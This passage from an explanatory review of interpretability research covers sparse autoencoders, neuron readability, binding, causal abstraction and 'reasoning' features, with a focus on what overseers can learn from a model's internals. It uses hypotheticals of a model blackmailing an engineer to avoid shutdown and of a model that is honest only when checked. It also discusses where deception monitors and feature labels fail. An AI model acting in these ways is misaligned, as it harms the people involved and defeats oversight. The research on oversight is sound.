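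But the soft-frozen SAEs are not entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests. With a fully frozen decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58, and editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. Training therefore adds something, but a dictionary can score well even if its features are not the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

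Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, instead randomized the language model, replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers so that the models had no knowledge of text. They then trained SAEs on the models' activations. An automated labelling system rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other quality scores were also broadly similar.

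A random network tends to give similar activations to similar inputs, so an SAE trained on it can find a feature for a word or topic that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify this structure. They also found that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. Their result is a reason to doubt the average scores and to check whether an untrained network would also have produced a given feature.

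In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare findings like these to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to social emotions. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

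By that standard, the evidence for some individual features is much stronger than the evidence for the dictionaries they come from. Few features in a large dictionary that matched a concept by chance would pass every test that the Golden Gate Bridge feature passed, including the tests with foreign-language text and steering.

### Different runs and different sizes

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares the features of SAEs that differ only in their seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, the design that did best on the artificial data, shared fewer features than the older design, which penalizes feature strengths.

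An auditor therefore can't treat one dictionary as the full list of a model's concepts. If it contains no feature for sabotage, a dictionary trained with another seed might. But the features that differ between runs could still be genuine. If a layer represents several million concepts and each dictionary has room for 131,000, two dictionaries could differ greatly and both be correct. In that case, larger dictionaries should add the missing features and leave the existing ones mostly unchanged.

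Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2, then moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others were close variants of features the smaller SAE already had, and could only replace them.

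The team also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many of them could be split into parts. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The second SAE had a dictionary of 2,304 parts, which accounted for about 55% of the variation among the first SAE's 49,152 feature directions. An SAE with a larger dictionary can therefore combine broad concepts into narrow ones instead of finding smaller building blocks.

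In a related effect called feature splitting, a larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes this in terms of the set of inputs that activate each feature. The broad feature's set is roughly the union of the narrow features' sets, which hardly overlap. Sparsity discourages overlap because an input in several sets would activate several features at once.

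"Einstein" and "scientist" may both correspond to something real in the network, and a researcher can choose the level of detail that suits the question. But these results undermine the hope of a complete list of basic features, because whether a concept has its own feature depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

The features also depend on the design of the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on activations from a small model, Pythia-160M. The most constrained kind uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, all of length one, and has no bias terms. These constraints push features that are often active together towards right angles, while looser designs leave more overlap between them. A right angle between two such features may therefore reflect the SAE's design more than the network.

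One way to choose among dictionaries is to compare them with concepts that people have already labelled. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) took these from concept bottleneck models, which are networks trained to base their predictions on human-labelled concepts. They tested whether a few SAE features could add up to each labelled concept's direction, and found that intermediate sparsity gave the best match. They acknowledge that the labels are human choices and can't show which decomposition is correct. The test also provides little information about concepts that nobody thought to label, which matter most in a search for hidden goals.

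### Features that stay silent

A dictionary can also contain the right feature but have it fail to fire. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent the first letter of a word. This is a convenient test because the right answer is obvious and a linear probe can read the letter from the activations. They found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not fire on some words that do, including "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction also encoded that the word starts with S. They called this effect feature absorption because the narrow feature had absorbed the general one's role.

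The arithmetic is the same as for the French contracts. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then p + c. Using both features takes a total strength of 2, while a single feature along (p + c)/√2 takes 1.41 and rebuilds the activation just as well. The SAE can still use p for other words that start with S, and because "short" always starts with S, c never occurs without p, so the SAE can do without a separate feature for c. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty.

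Zhang and colleagues define absorption generally as the failure of a feature for a broad concept to fire on some cases of a narrower concept under it. Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity wouldn't be enough to solve it. Researchers developed Matryoshka SAEs partly to reduce absorption, but these were among the designs that recovered fewer than one in ten of the features in the more realistic artificial test.

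Overseers might monitor a feature called "deception" to catch a model deceiving users. But if the dictionary has a separate feature for flattering users with false praise, the general deception feature may not activate when the model flatters them this way. The network's activations still contain the information, so a probe for deception might detect it. An inactive SAE feature is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

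### Are neurons already readable?

Neurons avoid part of this problem, because they are components of the network and don't change with a seed or a dictionary size. Researchers turned away from neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that first introduced researchers to superposition, but he now thinks it showed ordinary generalization. He also attributes the messy neurons of older image networks to problems with their architecture, and reports that after some standard improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in one such network's last layer are easy to interpret.

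His estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In many current models, a neuron computes its activation h from the incoming activation x as

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds h times a fixed vector w to the model's running activation. Here g and u are fixed lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Since u · x can be positive or negative, so can h, and Cammarata considers the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

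"One main job" has no strict definition here, and a pole that has one can also have smaller, related jobs. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and what they count as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations turned out to predict that the next word would be "boat". In smaller samples of strong activations, he found that about 97% weren't arbitrary mixtures.

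The estimate depends largely on what counts as "related". Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. It explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still has to work out which meaning applies. He treats the 90% figure as a rough guide and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

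His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) offered more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations by function. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

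They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Korznikov's baselines reached 87% on a similar test, so this figure alone is not strong evidence. The agents could also write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This result is more convincing, because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to allow it.

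inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figures come from a single model and leave out its shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, up from 7.8%. The same critics measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could read them all for each token.

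A question about one piece of behaviour may need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits through the neurons. The critics cite earlier work of this kind with approval. They haven't yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, but plan to with a labelling study.

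testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern: neurons may look tidy on familiar text and behave differently on the unusual inputs that matter for safety. The post proposes tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests asking whether an explanation tells people more than they would learn from reading the prompt.

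*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. It compares the network's neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and finds that the neurons give a less complete explanation and are harder to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet predates the architectural changes he credits with making neurons clearer.

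Even if each neuron represented a single concept, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the running activation has numbers, so the vectors that the neurons add can't all be at right angles to each other. Probes and many SAEs read the running activation, so they would still have to separate overlapping directions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examined those added vectors directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the Jacobian lens, which shows what words a vector makes the model more likely to say later. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change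 many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In one of their examples, from Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron can look mixed if judged by its inputs but consistent if judged by its output. The neuron fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". An overseer who knew only what the neuron adds would still need to look elsewhere in the network, or at the prompt, to learn which John the output refers to.

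## What does explaining reasoning require beyond a list of active concepts?

Suppose researchers solved the problems with dictionaries and labels, and an overseer could see every concept active in a model, each with the right name. If the list included "engineer", "affair" and "blackmail", the model might be planning to blackmail an engineer about an affair, but it might also be summarizing a thriller, or have considered blackmail and rejected it.

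A list of active concepts leaves out four things the overseer needs to know: who is doing what to whom, whether the model treats a concept as a goal or as something else, whether the concept affects what the model does, and whether a different explanation fits the evidence just as well.

### Who does what to whom

"Alice owes Bob" and "Bob owes Alice" contain the same concepts. If an activation were the sum of their directions, both sentences would produce the same activation, because addition gives the same result in any order. A model that can identify who owes the money must therefore represent which person has which role. Researchers use the term "binding" for this link between a role and whatever fills it.

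A network could have a separate feature for each combination, such as "Alice as the debtor". But Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that ordinary language would need a hopelessly large number of these features, and that they wouldn't capture how the combinations are related. They favour an older scheme, the tensor product representation. It has one list of numbers for each filler, such as Alice, and one for each role, such as debtor. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. The representation of a sentence is the sum of these products:

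h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

For example, let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let the debtor role be (1, 0) and the creditor role (0, 1). Each sentence then gives a grid of four numbers:

| | "Alice owes Bob": debtor | "Alice owes Bob": creditor | "Bob owes Alice": debtor | "Bob owes Alice": creditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying a grid by the debtor role's list gives the debtor column. For "Alice owes Bob" that column is (1, 0), the list for Alice, and for "Bob owes Alice" it is (0, 1), the list for Bob.

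To test whether real networks store information this way, Zhang and McCoy trained an encoder of this form to imitate their activations. Small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers still gave the right output 99.97% of the time when the imitation replaced the real activation. In three large language models given sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the encoder explained over 60% of the variation in the activation at the full stop. However, Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand and every sentence had the same form, so the result is weak evidence about activations on free text.

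*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) presents a tool that reads bindings from activations. When a model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the tool returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It uses ordinary probes to find the names and occupations, then compares them within a "binding subspace", a part of the activation space in which "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist".

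The probes, trained on simple templates, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Feng and colleagues tested them in three settings where models give answers that misstate their input: prompt injections, planted backdoors and gender bias. The propositions that the probes recovered matched the text even when the model's answers did not. This is encouraging for oversight, but the method can find only propositions built from a fixed list of relations and properties.

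Reading concept features may also work less well when facts change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on models that read about objects moving in and out of boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activation at the final token did not hold a consistent record of what was in all the boxes. An overseer may therefore be unable to read a model's current view of the world from a single token's activation.

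Bindings matter for safety because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Bag of Concepts?* to motivate a test of the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words. They gave three models sentences such as "The doctor treated the nurse" in several grammatical forms, and trained linear probes to detect who did the treating. Probes on the full activations were right about 98% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and probes on only the part the lens reads were right 57 to 59% of the time, no better than probes on a random part of the same size.

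The 98% is less impressive than it looks because the probes were tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues tested probes on a new pair, such as driver and passenger, accuracy on the full activations was at best 64%. The probes had mostly learned how each model represents particular pairs rather than a general direction for "the one who acts".

The lens's directions can matter to binding even if a probe can't read the roles from them. When the team removed the ten most active directions at the person's name in Gemma 3 27B, the model's accuracy on who did what fell from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions barely reduced it. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. The team also tried and failed to change the roles by steering, but that result is weak evidence because a check of the editing method failed on all three models.

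### Planning, believing and supposing

With the right bindings, an overseer could recover the proposition "the model blackmails the engineer" but still not know whether the model intends this, expects it, fears it or is only imagining it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding AI systems requires knowing their attitudes as well as their concepts. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is war, though both represent the same event.

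Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system would record another's attitudes, such as goals and judgments, as they change. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanism that produced it.

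In the blackmail case, a log like this would show whether the model was summarizing a thriller, rejecting blackmail or planning it. If the model were summarizing a thriller, the log would contain a judgment about what a character does. If the model had rejected blackmail, the log would contain a supposition followed by a decision against it. If the model were planning blackmail, the log would contain that goal and a link to what the blackmail was meant to achieve.

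Chalmers expects the project to take decades. A complete log is probably impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the log would have to keep to the most relevant attitudes or to those active at the time. He examines four existing methods and finds that each supplies only part of what a log needs:

| Method | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
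| Causal tracing | The location of a single fact in the network | Anything except beliefs, and facts that nobody thought to look for |
| Probes | Chosen concepts and some whole propositions | Goals, and cases in which nobody knows the truth |
| Sparse autoencoders | Concepts that nobody chose in advance | A way to combine them into propositions and attitudes |
| Chain of thought | Whole sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Assurance that they are accurate and complete |

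In causal tracing, researchers scramble a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restore the original activations a few at a time to see which ones bring "Paris" back. They can edit the layers identified this way so that the model places the tower in Rome and advises tourists to fly there. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so Chalmers doubts that the method has found a robust belief.

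He also points out an ambiguity in the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. An overseer can't tell from the label "sycophancy" whether a feature is active because the model is thinking about sycophancy or because the model is flattering someone without any such thought.

Some people object that AI systems can't have beliefs or desires because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that overseers can use less demanding notions of belief and desire. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, and distinguishing what it represents from what it aims for helps explain what it does. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories that suit AI systems better.

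According to theories of mental content, what an internal state represents depends on what it carries information about and how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on information, finding patterns that occur when blackmail is the topic. These patterns can't distinguish a goal from a belief, because both concern blackmail. We can distinguish them by how the system uses the state, since a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. A model that wanted to blackmail the engineer would look for proof of the affair, and if its first message failed to arrive, it would try to send another.

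### Concepts that are present but unused

A network can also represent a concept without using it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but no later part of the network uses this value. A probe could detect gender perfectly from this neuron, yet removing the neuron would not change the model's output.

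Labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder have the same limitation, because people and models usually write them from the passages that activate the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, start instead from the weights, which indicate which words a feature should make more likely. They set the feature to zero and measure how much the model's score changes for the word the feature should promote most. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a feature with a clear link to a group of words typically changed the score by 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 points for a comparable feature with no such link.

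Liu and Deng found a clear link to a group of words for only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models, using thresholds they chose. The other features may do something else, such as directing which earlier tokens the model attends to. Even for the clear cases, the experiment shows only that a feature affects the next word, not what part it plays in a chain of reasoning.

### Testing a whole algorithm

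Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim about several steps at once. Researchers compare a network with a simpler algorithm that it may be running by changing intermediate values in both and checking whether the two respond in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither.

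1. The researchers write down an algorithm with its intermediate steps. Here, B₁ records whether the shapes match, B₂ records whether the faces match, and the answer is yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.
2. They propose a place in the network for each intermediate step, such as a group of neurons or a set of directions.
3. They choose two inputs. In the base input, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. In the source input, the shapes differ.
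4. They run the algorithm on the base input but replace B₁ with its value from the source input. B₁ now says "different" and B₂ still says "same", so the algorithm answers no.
5. They make the same swap in the network. They run it on the source input, copy the activations from the place they proposed for B₁, and put these into a run on the base input.
6. They check whether the network also answers no, and repeat the test with many other pairs of inputs and with B₂.

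Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. A score of 100% means the proposed parts of the network behaved exactly like B₁ and B₂ in every test.

A proposed place can be as simple as two neurons. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues designed by hand, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the two shapes. Both neurons are zero if the shapes match, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so together they store B₁. In a network trained on the task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that worked like this. But they found B₁ and B₂ after rotating a layer's activation space, which means that the network stored them along directions in that space.

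Researchers have to propose where in the network each step happens. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can match under corresponding changes without anyone knowing where the network represents each variable. Researchers often let a training process search for the directions that give the best score, but this search can succeed for the wrong reason.

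The unused gender neuron shows how. Suppose someone claims that a model picks "is" for men and "are" for women, when it actually uses a direction for number, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Let the unused neuron be −2 for men and +2 for women. The activations, written as (gender, number), are then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman".

Now suppose the search picks the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along it. Giving the man's activation the woman's value along this direction adds (2, 2), which results in (0, 1). The number has changed from singular to plural, so the model writes "are", as the false rule predicts. The output changed because the swap moved a difference from a neuron the model ignores into a direction it uses.

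Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour shows that the rule is false, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". A false account would be harder to catch if it also predicted the ordinary behaviour. The team also found parasite features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

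### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even without such tricks, several algorithms can fit the same behaviour. The function XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The outputs always agree, but the intermediate steps do not:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
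|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside a network does not always settle which method it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, which are ways of assigning a logical step to each neuron.

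They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might run them. They found 159 arrangements with a perfect interchange score, including at least one for each algorithm. The team calls this a failure of identifiability, meaning the tests researchers use don't pick out a single explanation.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the explanations of a large language model this way, and the team accepts that its toy results might not carry over.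 But it thinks that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale should show why.

Researchers who search for directions face a further problem if they allow any mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some mapping then matches the two. The proof assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted mapping can recover the exact input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network output that answer, so researchers credit the network with reasoning that the mapping does.

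This happened in an experiment that used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". With flexible mappings, language models with random weights got a perfect interchange score for an algorithm that solves this task, even though the models couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after the model was trained.

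Some concepts may not be linear, like the days of the week, which lie around a circle, and researchers who allow only linear mappings would miss them. Linear mappings can also mislead, as parasite features show. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to allow only linear mappings, depending on how much reason there is to think that the network stores the concept along a direction.

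Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think explanation is still possible. They argue that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm being a good explanation of the network's behavior. A good explanation also predicts what the network will do in cases that weren't used to find the explanation. For example, a child who really compares two relations should still succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. If she fails, she had learned something narrower about faces.

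The experiments on random models support this reply. When the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, the flexible mapping stopped working. It had adapted to its training examples and had found no general algorithm in the network. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter's team struggled to learn the mappings guaranteed by the theorem. But this was true of only one of the algorithms in the team's main experiment, so the test on new cases is the better defence.

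Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that explanations don't have to be unique if they predict and control behaviour well. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. Chalmers also thinks that most things have more than one good explanation. This is reasonable when the explanations are at different levels of detail, or when they will never make different predictions about anything an overseer cares about. It is less reassuring when they make the same predictions about the tests but might make different ones about behaviour after release. If a model reports its own mistakes in every test, it might be honest, or it might report them only because it expects someone to check. These two explanations predict different behaviour only when the model believes that nobody will check.

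### What an explanation has to get right

An explanation of the blackmail would have to meet these requirements. Suppose the model threatens the engineer, and investigators propose that it believed the engineer was about to shut it down, wanted to prevent this, and used the affair as leverage. This explanation identifies who would do what to whom and separates what the model believed from what it wanted.

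The investigators can then change one part at a time. If the explanation is right, the model should threaten a colleague when they replace its representation of the engineer with that of the colleague, and it should make no threat when they make it believe that the shutdown has been cancelled. The main rival explanation might be that the model was continuing what looked like a thriller. If so, it should still write the threat when the shutdown is cancelled but the story stays just as dramatic. The investigators should also test cases they didn't use to form the explanation, such as a different secret or a different threat to the model.

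A list of active concepts is enough for much of oversight, because monitors and auditors often need only leads that someone will check. A monitor for the concept "blackmail" would also flag thrillers, but a person or another model could then read the conversation to find out whether the model was planning blackmail.

An explanation must cover more when overseers want to act on it or use it to clear a model of suspicion. Developers who want to remove a behaviour need to know what causes it and whether anything else in the model could also produce it. In the small XOR network, many different circuits could each produce the full behaviour alone, so disabling one might leave another working.

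Overseers also don't need to rule out every rival explanation. They have no reason to care which of two methods a model uses to compute XOR if both always give the same answer. But they do need evidence to tell a confused model from a scheming one, because they should respond to each differently.

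## Do features labelled "reasoning" track reasoning?

Some researchers have looked for features that correspond to steps in reasoning, such as doubting a result, trying another method or correcting a mistake. If the labels on these features were right, an overseer could see when a model was reconsidering a plan, perhaps even if the model didn't write that it was. But some words, such as "wait", are common in written reasoning, so a feature that detects the word "wait" would be active in many of the same places as a feature that detects a change of plan.

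### Features found through reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from that vocabulary. They compared solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with standard solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words typical of the model's reasoning, of the same kind as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, and gave each feature a ReasonScore:

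ReasonScore = R × H^0.7 − N

R is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after. N is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. If the feature responds to only one of them, such as "wait", H is 0 and the score can't be positive. A feature that responds to hesitant words in general can still get a positive score.

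The team read passages that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and kept the 46 features that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. To see whether these features affect reasoning, they steered the model with each one at twice its highest observed strength. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point and eight lowered it by two to four points. The team then tested the nine best, plus one that shortened the model's reasoning, on other benchmarks. An uncertainty feature gave the largest gain, raising accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 to 20 of the 30 problems.

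This is weak evidence for the labels. Four problems is a small difference, and the team reported no comparison with random features. A feature for the word "wait" might also help the model solve problems, because a model that has just written "wait" tends to check its work.

A comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no reasoning training, is more persuasive. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on this model with ordinary text and found no close match for any of the 46 features. They found 4% of the features after continuing the SAE's training on reasoning text, and 51 to 60% when they used both reasoning text and the reasoning model. If the features only detected words, the base model should have had more of them, since it processed the same words. But a match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the direction for "wait" could change enough to miss that threshold once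 a model has learned to follow the word with a correction.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a paper by other researchers, builds on these results and cites them as "direct evidence that sparse features can expose internal reasoning mechanisms".

### Moving features between prompts

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave school maths problems to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, using two kinds of prompt. One contained only the problem, and the other also contained three examples with step-by-step solutions. They then ran each model on the plain prompt but replaced the strengths of some SAE features with their values from the run with examples. If those features represented useful reasoning, the model should have given the correct answer a higher probability.

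The swap helped the larger model, but in the smaller one it had no reliable effect and sometimes did harm. However, randomly chosen features often helped the larger model more than the features that differed most between the two prompts. In one comparison, random features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 4.3, while the features that differed most raised it by 1.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many features.

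The information transferred from the worked examples may be something simpler than reasoning, such as the format of an answer. The swap took place in layer 2 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps.

### Inserting words and rewriting passages

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested "reasoning" labels by trying to break them. They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

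- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning.
- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words but keeps the logic.

To find candidates, they ran models on 1,000 passages of written reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

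d = (average on reasoning − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

They kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main runs, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium to large difference, but their activations on reasoning and ordinary passages still overlapped a lot. In one run with an average d of 0.83, a typical feature was more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary passage only 67% of the time. Most of the features were therefore unreliable detectors of reasoning even before the harder tests.

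Next, the team found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In the 14 main runs, this raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the candidates, depending on the run. With eight further runs, which used other models or other ways of ranking features, the range was 43 to 96%. Across the 1,400 candidates in the main runs, the effect was large (d of at least 0.8) for 44%, medium for 12%, small for 18% and negligible for 26%.

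The large effects are the strongest evidence against the "reasoning" labels, because they are about as big as the differences that made the features candidates. The small effects are weaker evidence, because a feature could respond slightly to "wait" and mainly to something else, and because Ma and colleagues scored each feature by whichever of several insertion methods worked best.

From each run, the team gave Gemini 3 Pro up to 20 candidate features that barely responded to inserted tokens. Gemini guessed what each feature detected and then wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the feature to at least half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that should bring the activation below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini judged the feature on all the evidence.

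None of the 248 features in the main runs or the 126 in the further runs qualified as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

The team also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked features:

| Feature | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
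| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Several of the changes are large drops, though the abstract describes them as minimal. GPQA consists of four-option science questions, so guessing would score 25%. Scores of 13.6% and 20.2% suggest that steering left the model unable to give usable answers to many questions. Steering that disrupts the model this much can't establish what the features represent.

### Why sparsity might favour cue words

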